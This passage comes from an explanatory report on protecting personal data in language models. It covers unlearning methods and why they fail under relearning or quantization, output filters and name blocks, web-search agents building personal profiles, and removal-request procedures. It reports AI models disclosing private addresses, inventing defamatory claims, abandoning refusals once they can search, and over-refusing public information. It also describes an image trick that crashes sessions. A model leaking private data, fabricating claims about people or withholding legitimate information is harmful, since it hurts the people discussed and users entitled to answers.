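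It's hard to say whether the nurse's case is easier or harder than those in the benchmarks. Maini and colleagues are optimistic that a model can lose facts about people who appear only a few times without much harm to the rest. But *PrivUn* (2026) argues that phone numbers and similar details behave differently from general knowledge, because nothing else follows from them logically. In its tests, side effects spread to facts that had changed the parameters in similar ways, rather than to facts related in the real world. Removing the nurse's number might then damage the model's recall of the ministry's public phone number more than its recall of the budget vote, and testing on a retain set about the vote wouldn't reveal this.

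Invented people could be a better test if researchers mixed text about them into the main training data. LACUNA does something like this, as Wei and colleagues did with the Hubble models. A useful next step would be to include two people with the same name, a minister and a nurse, and try to remove a single fact about the nurse. TOFU, RWKU and KnowUnDo are not designed to test this.

### Building the forget set

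All of these experiments start with a list of facts to remove, but a company handling a real request about a person must first find those facts. Maini and colleagues treat finding this list, called the forget set, as a separate problem, which TOFU avoids by supplying the set. Staufer built the WikiMem audit so that a company could check which facts a model associates with someone and list only those.

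The company could instead ask the nurse for her number, but she would then be sending it to a company that may never have linked it to her, and an engineer would feed it to the model again during unlearning. Jin and colleagues warn that this can cause a second leak. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same objection to methods that need the original data, but accepts that a developer can't remove a person's influence without any information about the data.

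Li and colleagues add that a company can't easily check what people submit. Someone could pose as the nurse and hand in a list that includes the minister's votes. A malicious list could also contain text that damages the model or makes the removal reversible. They therefore want the person to supply only a name or a short description, and the model to generate the rest.

Their system, MAGE, asks the model about the person many times and counts how often each name, place or event comes up. It keeps the items that recur, asks about those in turn, and links them into a network. It uses the strongest links to write questions for the forget set. It also writes questions about related people, to protect the facts about them. In earlier RWKU experiments by Jin and colleagues, gradient ascent on Llama 3 removed about as much with forget text written by the model as with text from Wikipedia, and the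 score on neighbouring facts was 79.0 instead of 68.1.

This works less well for someone like the nurse. If the company enters only "Anna Keller", the model will mostly produce facts about the minister, and MAGE would list those for removal even though they ought to stay. A description such as "a nurse who once belonged to this sports club" should help if the model has learned enough to connect it with her. MAGE also takes repeated answers as a sign that the model memorized them, and doesn't check whether they are true. Staufer and Morehouse found that models often give the same default answers about people who don't exist, so the list could fill up with false answers and never include her real number.

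A company could instead search for the number in its own training data, or ask her for it and test whether the model gives it a higher probability than random numbers. Either way, the company has to handle the number, though it could delete it after the test. To remove the number from the model, gradient ascent and NPO require the true digits in the forget set, whereas training the model to say "I don't know" requires only the question. But in Jin and colleagues' tests, this last method left the most information recoverable through fill-in-the-blank prompts.

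## Does the removal last, and can it be proved?

Suppose an engineer has used one of these methods and the model no longer gives the nurse's phone number. The number may be gone from the parameters or only hidden, and a hidden number can come back.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. If the method removes the nurse's number completely, it should produce the same parameters as it would have if the number had ended in 7 instead of 4, apart from the randomness of training. Any other difference means that the parameters still carry information about the last digit.

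Nobody can directly check billions of parameters to see whether a fact is gone, so Deeb and Roger estimated how much remained. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to forget a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events. Then they retrained it on some of those facts and tested it on the others. The year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so the model could do well on the others only if it still contained them.

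After extra training, the unlearned models' accuracy on facts from their original training returned to at least 88% of what the untouched model reached with the same extra training. This held for all three methods tested, including gradient difference. The figure slightly overstates how much information survived, because guessing among four options already gives 25% accuracy, but most of it was clearly still there. Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem, even when it badly damaged the rest of the model.

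The result was different for invented birthdays that the model had learned in a separate, later round of training. For two of the three methods, the recovery figure was below 35%, which is close to guessing, since a model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31%. In TOFU, the model also learns about the invented authors in a later round, so good results on it may be weak evidence about the nurse's number, which the model learned in its original training.

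Hidden facts can also return by accident. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored what two methods had suppressed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes failures of this kind to syntax, which suggests that the sentence structure of new training text can matter as well as its subject. A firm that has never heard of the nurse might therefore restore her number by downloading a model and training it on its own customer emails.

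### What compression undoes

People who run a model on modest hardware often compress it by quantization, which rounds each parameter to one of a small number of values. *QUAIL* (2026) explains why this can reverse unlearning. Suppose a group of parameters ranges from −0.8 to 0.8. With 4 bits there are 16 values, spaced 0.1 apart. If unlearning moves one parameter from 0.31 to 0.33, both round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits the values are about 0.006 apart, so the change remains.

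*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) first showed that compressing a language model can bring back knowledge it was made to forget. According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge returned in that study. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that models made to forget BBC News articles kept, on average, about 13% of the original knowledge before 4-bit compression and about 54% after it.

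The results behind the average vary widely. With NPO and a retain set, compression raised the score for word-for-word recall from 0.3 to 33.2. It raised the score for knowledge of the articles only from 46.1 to 51.4, mainly because that score was already high. A company that tested only word-for-word recall before compression would have concluded that the removal had worked.

Compressing a model by rounding its parameters can undo selective removal. An engineer who wants to protect the facts about the minister tries to change the parameters as little as possible, but rounding is most likely to erase small changes.

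### Removal, suppression and legal duty

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), the best-known critique of unlearning, argues that people use the word for two technical aims and then assume that achieving either one satisfies the law. The aims are removing the influence of particular training data from the parameters and suppressing certain outputs. The paper classes most methods for language models, including those that adjust the parameters, as suppression.

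Suppression can't replace removal, because the information may still be in the parameters. If a law requires a company to take someone's data out of the training set, the company doesn't comply by making the model decline to repeat it.

Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without a phone number might still generate it from what it knows about other numbers. They are right, but this hardly matters for the nurse, because if eight digits are unknown, a random guess is right once in 100 million attempts. In their more worrying example, a user gives the model some public details about a person, and the model infers the person's illness from what it has learned about similar people. If the minister's absences and age point to a diagnosis, deleting every page that states it won't stop the model from inferring it.

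Whether removal or suppression matters legally depends on the complaint. If someone objects that a company used their data without permission, removal from the training data may be enough, even if the model can still make inferences about them. If they object to what the chatbot tells strangers, suppression is more relevant. Bogen and colleagues compare suppression to a 2019 CJEU ruling that required Google to keep links out of search results in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. They doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full compliance and want policymakers to judge companies by whether they make reasonable efforts.

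The distinction is sound, but a method that falls between the two aims can still be useful. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require complete removal, since it could be enough to make the information hard to reach. The EDPB's test also depends on how likely someone is to obtain the data, so a method could pass it without removing the data perfectly.

### Methods designed to last

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) offer the most promising reply in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They first showed that a model can retain knowledge that doesn't appear in its answers. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, then adjusted the first until its outputs almost exactly matched those of the second. When they taught both models Korean, the adjusted one learned it much faster because its parameters still held much of what it had learned before.

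They then trained a new model, starting from random parameters, to imitate a model that had gone through unlearning, a step called distillation. The new model copied the desired behaviour and, in some tests, was nearly as slow to relearn the unwanted skill as a model that had never been taught it. A version that needs less computation partly scrambles the old parameters with random noise, then repairs the model by distillation. At its strongest setting, the removal lasted as well as it did with retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation.

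Lee and colleagues worked mainly with small models and tested broad abilities such as Korean and multiplication, so their results don't show that the method would remove one phone number. The method also costs far too much to run for a single request. But developers already distil large models into smaller ones to save money, and they could make any pending removals just before they distil.

Other recent methods keep the existing parameters and try to make the change more durable:

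- *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a further stage after ordinary unlearning. With every method it was added to, less of the removed knowledge returned after both targeted and harmless further training, though some still did.
- *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports better resistance than gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training, but less than retraining. This was on TOFU, where facts may be unusually easy to remove for good.
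- *KUDA* (2026) reports that its forgetting survived 8-bit and 4-bit compression, with some loss of general ability at 4 bits.
- Wang and colleagues imitate the rounding during unlearning. For NPO with a retain set, this lowered the score for forgotten knowledge after compression from 51.4 to 34.3, but the score for knowledge the model should keep also fell, from 48.2 to 37.2.

*Forgetting That Sticks* concentrates the change in the few parameters that seem to hold the fact. If an engineer puts a change of the same overall size into one ten-thousandth of the parameters, each of them moves about 100 times as far. Setting a minimum size for each change guarantees that the edit survives the rounding used in compression. But an edit that survives still leaves the fact recoverable if it misses one of the backup routes that Hochman and colleagues found.

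Developers' tests of their own methods also warrant caution. Deeb and Roger examined an earlier method built to resist further training. After a more thorough search of training settings, they restored accuracy to the original model's level.

### Why absence is hard to prove

An auditor who gets the nurse's number out of a model has good evidence that the model holds it. But Xu, Du and colleagues warn that some aggressive tests can make a model produce text it never learned, so the auditor should also run the same test with a number that was never in the training data.

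Showing that the number is gone is much harder, because the auditor can ask only a limited number of questions. Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 questions at random from those that users ask about the nurse, and none reveals the number. The auditor can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such questions would reveal it. A million such questions could still produce up to about 1,000 leaks. The calculation also doesn't cover unusual questions, or the model after someone compresses it.

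Deeb and Roger's test can detect knowledge that ordinary questions miss, but it can't prove that a fact is gone either. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, training on some facts might not bring back the others. The test also needs many removed facts that are unrelated to one another, so a company couldn't run it for the nurse alone, though it could for a batch of phone numbers from different people.

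A model can also infer a removed fact from related facts it keeps. *GONE* (2026) tests for this using chains of facts from Wikidata. Suppose a company removes "Tomas Reed was convicted of fraud" but keeps "the council's treasurer that year was convicted of fraud" and "Reed was the council's treasurer that year". The model can still infer Reed's conviction by combining the two facts it kept. To prevent this, the company would have to remove one of them as well, and both may belong to the public record.

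The risk also depends on the method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measured how closely each fact was linked to others. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more easily. One method, which overrides the model's usual answers, weakened this pattern. Another, gradient ascent with a penalty for other changes, reversed it, so that well-connected facts were the least likely to remain. The correlations were modest, averaging −0.14 to −0.25, but they suggest that an isolated fact such as a phone number may be among the harder ones for gradient ascent to remove.

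Few researchers check whether removal lasts. Xu, Du and colleagues compared five prominent sets of tests for language models and found that only two retested the removed material after changing the model, and both did so in a limited way. An auditor can also examine how the company made the model. The EDPB lets authorities consider code reviews and theoretical analysis alongside test results, although none of these is conclusive alone. Training records that show the club page was never used are probably better evidence than the model's failure to answer questions about it, however many are asked.

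### What certified unlearning guarantees

Certified unlearning replaces testing with a mathematical proof. In the usual definition, the following holds for any behaviour of the model, such as stating the nurse's number:

P(behaviour, after unlearning) ≤ e^ε × P(behaviour, after retraining without the data) + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. Suppose ε is 1, δ is one in a million, and a retrained model would output the number once in 100 million attempts. The certified model would then output it at most about 1.03 times in a million. Nearly all of that comes from δ, so a certificate with a large δ guarantees little. Unlike a test, the proof covers questions nobody has thought to ask.

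These proofs work best for simple models, such as a basic spam filter, whose training has a single best solution. A developer can calculate how far removing one example would move that solution, adjust the parameters to match, and add noise to hide the remaining error. A language model's training has no single best solution to calculate from. Bogen and colleagues report that nearly all such methods are for models that classify or predict, and that they don't readily transfer to models that generate text.

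A certificate also covers only the data that someone identified. If the company lists the club page but misses a copy on another site, the proof can be valid even though the model retains the number. Some people argue that differential privacy makes both later removal and the search for copies unnecessary, which is reasonable for a number that appears on one page but not for one that appears on dozens.

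### One request after another

A company that receives removal requests every week has to consider their combined effect on the model. If each removal lowered the model's accuracy on the facts it should keep by 0.1% of its current value, 1,000 removals would leave about 37% of the original accuracy. Real damage may not accumulate this steadily, but Jin and colleagues found that a model began to collapse when they used gradient ascent to make it forget 30 people.

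Each new removal trains the model further, which may bring back facts removed earlier, so the company should retest old removals after each new one. Even with only one check per person each time, 1,000 requests would require 500,500 checks if handled one at a time, or 5,500 if handled in batches of 100.

Xu, Du and colleagues got more encouraging results with ToolDelete, a method that makes a model forget how to use particular software tools. Removing 20% of the tools lowered the score on those tools from 75.7 to 28.7, while the score on the others hardly changed. Removing them in several steps preserved performance almost as well as removing them all at once. But the researchers reported one combined score for all the removed tools, so the model's ability to use the first ones could have partly returned unnoticed.

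Another method, O³, puts the changes in small add-on modules, with a detector that controls when they are activated. It preserves other abilities better than the methods it was compared with, but needs extra storage and computation. It leaves the original parameters unchanged, so it is closer to an output control than to removal. For a company with many requests, the most dependable approach is probably to collect them and apply them in the next full training run, but people may wait months.

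### Copies that nobody can recall

If the company runs the model only on its own servers, it can replace the old version everywhere. If it has published the parameters, it can release a corrected version, but copies of the old one will remain on other people's computers. Some people will have compressed the old version, and others will have trained it further and published the result under a new name. The nurse's number may be in all of these copies.

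Xu, Du and colleagues cite research in which comparing a model before and after unlearning exposed information about what had been removed. If a developer publishes both versions, anyone can make that comparison.

The law applies to some of the copies. Nolte and colleagues argue that if a model contains personal data, then storing, sharing or fine-tuning it counts as processing those data. The nurse could therefore send requests to a platform that hosts the model or a firm that uses it. She would first have to find these companies, and the GDPR doesn't apply to people who use a copy for purely personal purposes. Even if a firm replies that it has deleted its copy, the developer has no way to verify this.

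### Which methods could meet the legal standard?

The EDPB doesn't put a number on an "insignificant" likelihood. Its test is for whole models, but it is also useful for measuring one person's request. Because the test covers unintended reuse or disclosure of the model, it surely also covers compression and ordinary further training, which people routinely do to downloaded models.

| Method | Company keeps the model on its servers | Company publishes the model |
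|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the page and its copies | Yes, unless the model can infer the fact | Yes, but only for the new version |
| Differential privacy from the start | Yes, for facts on very few pages | Yes, for facts on very few pages |
| Unlearning, then distillation into a new model | Plausible, but needs tests on single facts | Plausible, but only for the new version |
| Adjusting or editing the existing parameters | Possibly, with repeated tests | No, on present evidence |

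The methods in the first three rows could plausibly meet the standard for the nurse's number, because they start from fresh parameters or limit what the model learns from any one page. None of them can stop a model from inferring the minister's diagnosis or Reed's conviction from facts it rightly keeps.

Adjusting the existing parameters is harder to judge when the model stays on the company's servers. Outsiders can't compress or retrain it, so they would have to get the number by asking questions. But the company may compress the model to save money, or update it. Either change would make earlier tests poor evidence, so the company would have to repeat them on the version people use.

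## What can be withheld when the model answers or searches the web?

A company that can't reliably remove the nurse's phone number from the model's parameters can still use output controls, which take fewer resources than unlearning and are quick to change.

### Refusals, classifiers and fixed blocks

After a model's initial training, a developer can train it to refuse certain requests, such as one for a home address, by having people or other models rate sample answers. The model responds to the meaning of a request, so it can in principle withhold a nurse's phone number and still give a minister's office number. However, it may respond differently if the request is reworded. In August 2025 OpenAI stated that it trains its models to decline requests for certain data about individuals, "even if publicly available".

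An output classifier is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads a draft answer and estimates how likely it is to contain something forbidden. If the estimate is above a threshold, the user doesn't see the answer. Contact details are hard to classify because a phone number looks the same whether it belongs to a government office or a private home. As with Privacy Filter, a setting that catches more private numbers also blocks more office numbers.

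Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers about people, and 1% of them contain a private detail. A classifier that catches 95% of those answers and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest would let 500 answers with private details through. It would also block 19,800 harmless answers, about twice the 9,500 it would block correctly.

A fixed block is much simpler. The program compares the text with a list and stops the answer if it finds a match. The company can add an entry in minutes, and rewording the question doesn't get around the block if the answer still contains the listed text. But the block stops any answer containing that text, whatever the answer is about.

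### What the published rules allow

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company's models should behave, says they should not give out private or sensitive information about people, "even if the information is available somewhere online". The models should provide information about public figures that is "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure".

In one example, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The model should give the contact details of the mayor's office, and refusing counts as a violation. If the user asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, the model should decline. The model should also answer a request for a list of local estate agents with their contact details, because the agents advertise for customers.

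This matches the grid of roles and facts, which withholds private phone numbers whatever the person's role. The rule is less helpful for Tomas Reed. It makes privacy depend partly on context, but it doesn't define a public figure or mention old convictions.

The rule is also different for information the user supplies. If someone uploads an alumni directory, the model should extract the names and phone numbers, since the user already has them. Likewise, if someone pastes in the club page, the model can put the nurse's number in a table. This adds little risk for a single page, but it could add more for a large collection of pages about one person.

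OpenAI replaced this version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new one is organised around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The example of the mayor's mobile number has the same weakness, because hardly anyone would think the model should reveal it.

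Chatbots from different companies give different reasons for refusing. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, asked four of them whether they could provide someone's home address, and all four declined. Anthropic's Claude replied that this would mean "sharing private personal information without their consent". Google's Gemini cited privacy and safety and offered to look for an office address. ChatGPT's reply referred to "a private person's precise address", and Meta AI gave no reason.

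These are single replies, not policies, but their reasons would lead to different results if a company applied them literally. A rule based on consent would withhold too much, including Minister Keller's budget vote, because nobody asked for her consent before reporting it. A rule that protects only private people would leave her home address unprotected.

Sherman then asked where else he could find an address. Gemini named several people-search websites. ChatGPT described the kinds of places to look and named such companies only when he asked for them. A determined user therefore needed one or two more questions after the refusal to learn where to look.

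### The names ChatGPT couldn't say

In November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT could not answer the question "Who is David Mayer?" It began a reply, deleted it and showed an error message, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). 404 Media reported the same behaviour for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists three more names: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

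Ars Technica attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter. The names didn't trigger errors when developers used OpenAI's models directly, so the block was in the ChatGPT service, not in the model's parameters. An app built on the same model could still discuss all six people.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. It later lifted the block on David Mayer, explaining that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name". It didn't explain the other five blocks.

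Hood's case has the clearest history. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely said he had been imprisoned for bribery. In fact he was a whistleblower who had exposed corporate misconduct. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and according to Ars Technica, this may have been the origin of the name filter. Turley had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him, citing a newspaper article that didn't exist.

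Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had publicly described how to use the GDPR to make OpenAI delete his data. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* infers that the company responded by blocking his name. That seems plausible, but complaints don't fully explain which names were blocked. Zittrain had not complained, and ChatGPT responded normally to the name of Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation.

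Hood had good reason to want the bribery claim stopped. The model had probably invented it, so an output control was the obvious remedy. But the block on his name also kept true information from voters, who could no longer ask ChatGPT about their mayor or the wrongdoing he had helped to expose.

Blocking a name also affects other people who share it. Ars Technica estimates that hundreds or even thousands of people are called David Mayer, and gives the example of a teacher who can't get help with a class list because one pupil has that name. Blocks can also be used for sabotage. The engineer Riley Goodside showed that an image containing "David Mayer" in barely legible type could end a ChatGPT session. A website owner might stop ChatGPT from processing a page by adding a blocked name to it.

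A block is also easy to get around by changing the name slightly. Some people guessed that the block was meant for the film producer David Mayer de Rothschild, who denied requesting one, but ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild" normally. Techdirt argues that name blocks are an easy way to avoid legal threats but can't work at scale. It is probably right, because a company that received thousands of requests would have to block many common names.

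### A block on "Anna Keller"

Suppose the nurse complains and the company blocks her name, Anna Keller, which is also the finance minister's. A voter who asks how the minister voted on the budget will get an error message as soon as the answer reaches that name. If the chatbot searches the web, it may also be unable to summarise any article that names the minister. The nurse can't use the chatbot to improve her CV either, because her name is on it.

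The block may not even protect her number. If someone asks for the phone number of the club's former treasurer, the chatbot could answer with only the digits, and the block wouldn't trigger because the answer doesn't contain her name. The table compares the block with other controls the company could use.

| Control | Nurse's phone number | Minister's budget vote | Minister's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
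| Block on the name | Withheld if the answer includes the name | Lost if the answer includes the name | Withheld if the answer includes the name |
| Block on the digits | Withheld in any format the filter recognises | Kept | Not affected |
| Classifier for private contact details | Usually withheld | Kept | Not affected |
| Trained refusal | Usually withheld, depending on the wording | Usually kept | Withheld if the training covered health |

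Blocking the phone number is a better choice for the nurse. A number normally belongs to one subscriber, so the filter wouldn't block information about namesakes. The filter would have to ignore spaces and country codes when it compares numbers. The company could also store the number in scrambled form, as California's deletion platform does.

This doesn't work for the diagnosis or for Reed's conviction. People can word either fact in many ways, and the same words are true of many other people. A control for these facts has to depend on what the answer means and whom it is about.

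Entrepreneur reported that after OpenAI lifted the block on David Mayer, ChatGPT replied that the name could refer to several people and asked for more context. Asking for context also makes sense when a user asks about Anna Keller. If the user means the minister, the chatbot can discuss her vote. If the user means the nurse, it can answer harmless questions but decline to give her number. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told The Wall Street Journal that data protection needs ways to make shared names unique. A clarifying question does this fairly well for one conversation if the user answers honestly.

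### How often do these controls fail?

An output control can fail by giving out private details or by withholding legitimate ones. The best-known test of the first kind is from December 2025, when the technology site Futurism asked xAI's chatbot Grok about 33 people who were not public figures. Sherman reports that Grok gave correct, current home addresses for at least 10 of them and current work addresses for four others.

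That is about 30%, but the sample was so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 49%, even if Futurism had picked the people at random. Screenshots showed that Grok attributed at least some of the addresses to a data broker, so removing those addresses from the model's parameters would not have been enough to stop Grok from giving them out.

Sherman contrasts Grok with the four chatbots that refused his own request, but the two tests are not equivalent. His question named nobody, so there was no address to find, and a chatbot that refuses a general question might still answer one about a real person. The contrast suggests that companies differ in how strict they are, but it can't show by how much.

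Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for the opposite error, refusing to share information that should be public. OpenAI's rules count refusing to give a mayor's office phone number as a mistake, but they don't include how often its models do this. Without such a figure, a low rate of leaks is hard to interpret, because a chatbot that refused every question about a named person would pass Futurism's test perfectly and still be useless to voters.

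A fairer test would ask paired questions about the same official, such as their office and private phone numbers, or a vote and a diagnosis. It would report both how often the model withholds the public fact and how often it reveals the private one. Some of the officials should share their names with private people, since name blocks do the most damage in those cases.

### What changes when a model can search

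Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, measured how much web access adds to what a model can reveal. They tested chatbots, agents (systems that can carry out many steps by themselves) and human experts on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and checked every fact by hand. The table gives the results for GPT-4o in different setups and for the human experts.

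| Setup | Facts given per person | Correct | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without web search | 3.7 | 0% | 10% |
| Chatbot with web search | 7.6 | 71% | 0% |
| Chatbot with search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92% | 0% |
| Agent built for the study | 70.3 | 92% | 30% |
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | – |

The human experts took about 18 minutes per person and the GPT-4o agent about five. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a profile cost less than $3, though it took about 21 minutes. Chen and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 to run the agent on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. It produced 68 facts per person in six minutes on average, and the volunteers confirmed that 92% were correct.

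Researchers have unusually detailed public records, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for the nurse. But the models are well behind today's, so the figures are probably too low for current systems. Search didn't reliably make chatbots accurate. With plain web search, three of the five tested were right less than 10% of the time, so a chatbot that searches can still make a false claim about someone.

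Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 70% of requests and a Qwen model declined 97%, though this may partly reflect a lack of information rather than concern for privacy. With search and reasoning switched on, neither model declined any requests, even though they could then find real information about people and refusing would have done more to protect privacy.

Gemini's "deep research" mode was an exception that refused every request, which shows that a company can combine web access with strict refusals. When Chen and colleagues added a written instruction to decline privacy-related tasks, it had no effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and stage of the work, and stopped about 7% of attempts in the other. They think the instruction failed because the agent's requests looked like routine procedures.

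### How harmless facts become harmful together

One volunteer had posted about cafés and restaurants on a public account. No single post was sensitive, but together they revealed a weekly journey between two cities, the location of the family home and the person's approximate wealth. The volunteer was shocked to see these details, none of which appeared in any one source.

The same could happen to the nurse. A hospital newsletter might mention her ward, the club's website might list its training evenings, and a neighbour's photo might show her street. Each publisher had an ordinary reason for posting its page. Someone who combines the pages can work out where she will be on a Thursday evening and when her home is empty. The harm comes from the combination, so she may have no single page or fact to point to in a complaint.

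The CJEU worried about such profiles in *Google Spain*, but the person searching then still had to read the pages and connect them. That effort gave ordinary people some protection, because few strangers would spend hours researching them. Much of that protection is gone now that a profile costs $3.

Chen and colleagues also surveyed 60 people, who rated combined profiles as more invasive than individual facts but disagreed widely about whether investigating public information violates privacy. Both views make sense under contextual integrity. It is appropriate for readers of the hospital newsletter to know where the nurse works, but she never agreed to let a stranger combine that with her address.

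Controls that check one fact at a time are poorly suited to this problem, because a profile of the nurse could consist entirely of facts that a model may state individually. A better control would examine the whole task and detect that an agent was running dozens of searches about one private person. It would also need to take the person's role into account, because a journalist who connects the minister's votes with her property and her husband's contracts is doing much the same thing, and the public benefits from the result.

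### Is it still worth changing the parameters?

Web search considerably weakens the case for removing facts from the parameters. The audits by Staufer and Morehouse suggest that a model holds few specific facts about ordinary people, and the chatbots in Chen and colleagues' study got almost nothing right without search. Removing the nurse's number from the parameters may achieve very little if the club page is still online, because the chatbot can fetch the number in seconds.

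Retrieval is also easier to control, because the system has the URL of each page it uses. A company could exclude data brokers' sites from its searches, as OpenAI already tries to do for its training data. This would probably have kept Grok from giving out some of the people's addresses it did, without anyone having to decide who was a public figure.

It also makes delisting possible. The chatbot could ignore the club page when someone asks about the nurse, but still use it to answer a question about training times. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* asks people for the web addresses that ChatGPT cited, so a request can name a specific address to remove. That resembles delisting, although OpenAI promises only to keep the information out of ChatGPT's responses. The page stays online and in search engines unless the person contacts the website and the search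 companies separately.

Citations can also show people where to complain. The nurse may have forgotten the club page, but a link in the chatbot's answer would lead her to it. If the club then deletes the page, every search engine and chatbot eventually loses access to it. Chen and colleagues helped some volunteers make erasure requests using evidence from the volunteers' profiles, and publishers removed the original pages and later copies.

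Retrieved information can be more up to date, too. If a court overturns Reed's conviction, a chatbot that retrieves the latest report can give the outcome, while a model that relies on its parameters may repeat outdated information until the next training run. In principle a correction could reach users within days, once the search index is refreshed, but it is unclear how quickly this happens in chatbots. Chen and colleagues describe AI search tools that still showed personal details, including phone numbers, after people had deleted the original posts.

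Delisting doesn't carry over perfectly from search engines to chatbots. Suppose the company delists the old newspaper article for searches on Reed's name. A user asks about fraud on the council, and the chatbot finds the article and names him. A search engine could also lead a reader to that page, but the chatbot now has the article in the conversation. If the user then asks "What else do you know about Tomas Reed?", it can mention his conviction without searching again. The company would therefore have to control both which pages a search for Reed's name returns and what the chatbot says about him.

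Changing the parameters is still worthwhile in some cases. People can run a downloaded model offline, where delisting has no effect. Facts in the parameters might also help an agent find the right person, for instance if the model has learned which town the nurse lives in. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, but it seems likely for people with common names.

The strongest case is a fact that has disappeared from the web. If the club deletes its page and no copies remain, a web search can no longer find the nurse's number, but a model trained on the page two years earlier might still reveal it. Until the company removes the number from the parameters or replaces the model, only a refusal or filter would protect her.

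## Who decides on a removal request, and how well does that work?

The company that runs a chatbot usually decides first whether to remove a fact about someone. A regulator or court normally gets involved only if the person objects to the company's answer. OpenAI publishes its procedure for ChatGPT, so we can follow the nurse's request from start to finish.

### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI accepts removal requests from anyone, including people who have never used ChatGPT. They have to argue that the information is "inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant, or no longer appropriate", which is close to the CJEU's wording in *Google Spain*. The nurse would submit her phone number, links to the ChatGPT conversations where it appears, detailed reasons for removing it, a contact email address and proof of identity.

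She will probably have the most trouble with the links. Staufer and Morehouse point out that people routinely look themselves up in search engines, but that the same check works badly with a language model, because a personal detail may appear in some contexts and not in others. If she asks ChatGPT for her own number and it refuses, she has no conversation to link to. A stranger might still get the number by wording the question differently, and would have no reason to tell her.

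Her proof of identity shows only that her name is Anna Keller, which is also the minister's name. It doesn't show that the phone number is hers, so attaching a phone bill would help.

OpenAI then weighs nine factors. None is decisive, and a strong one can outweigh several others. The table applies the factors to a fact about each of the three people.

| Factor | Nurse Keller's number | Minister Keller's diagnosis | Reed's conviction |
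|---|---|---|---|
| Role in public life | None that involves the number | In office, but the fact is private | Former councillor |
| Accuracy | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Ongoing relevance | She left the club long ago | Depends on her present health | Twenty years old |
| Sensitivity | Private contact detail | Health data | Damaging to his reputation |
| Public interest | None | Little, unless it affects her work | Strong if he defrauded the council |
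| Impact on the person | Calls from strangers | Loss of medical privacy | Could cost him a job |
| Official sources | No | No | Court records |
| Convictions or misconduct | No | No | Yes, but long ago |
| Childhood information | No | No | No |

The nurse's request should succeed easily. The minister should get her diagnosis removed but not her budget vote, so she would do better to list each fact separately than to ask OpenAI to remove everything about her. Reed's result is hard to predict because OpenAI doesn't publish how much weight it gives each of the nine factors, and two reviewers could apply the same factors to his conviction and reach opposite decisions.

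OpenAI judges accuracy from what the person sends and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". If a higher court had overturned Reed's conviction, he could send the judgment and would have a strong case. If he says the newspaper exaggerated his part in the fraud, OpenAI has only his word against the article and probably won't remove the information.

A successful request removes personal data only from ChatGPT's responses, so the data may still appear in other firms' apps built on the same model. OpenAI's instructions include no deadline, internal appeal process or figures on how many requests the company grants. A person unhappy with the answer can complain to a data protection authority.

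### Requests to other companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral must also answer requests from people in the EU, but the GDPR doesn't prescribe a form or a list of factors. Anthropic's and Mistral's privacy policies describe the general rights to erasure and objection, and give a contact for requests. Google's privacy notice for Gemini also says people may be able to have inaccurate personal data in its answers corrected. When Meta introduced a form for generative AI in 2023, it told some people that it couldn't process their requests without evidence that its AI had output their personal information. OpenAI's request for links creates much the same obstacle.

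In the IAPP article that argued for separating public from non-public persons, law professor Lokke Moerel reports that many providers have a dedicated channel for requests and respond by blocking outputs. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* also describes filtering as the solution companies seem to have adopted, but calls it imperfect because it doesn't delete the data in the ordinary sense.

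The nurse would have to repeat the process with every company, and might need separate evidence from each chatbot. A company that accepts her request doesn't have to tell the others.

### Google's record with search results

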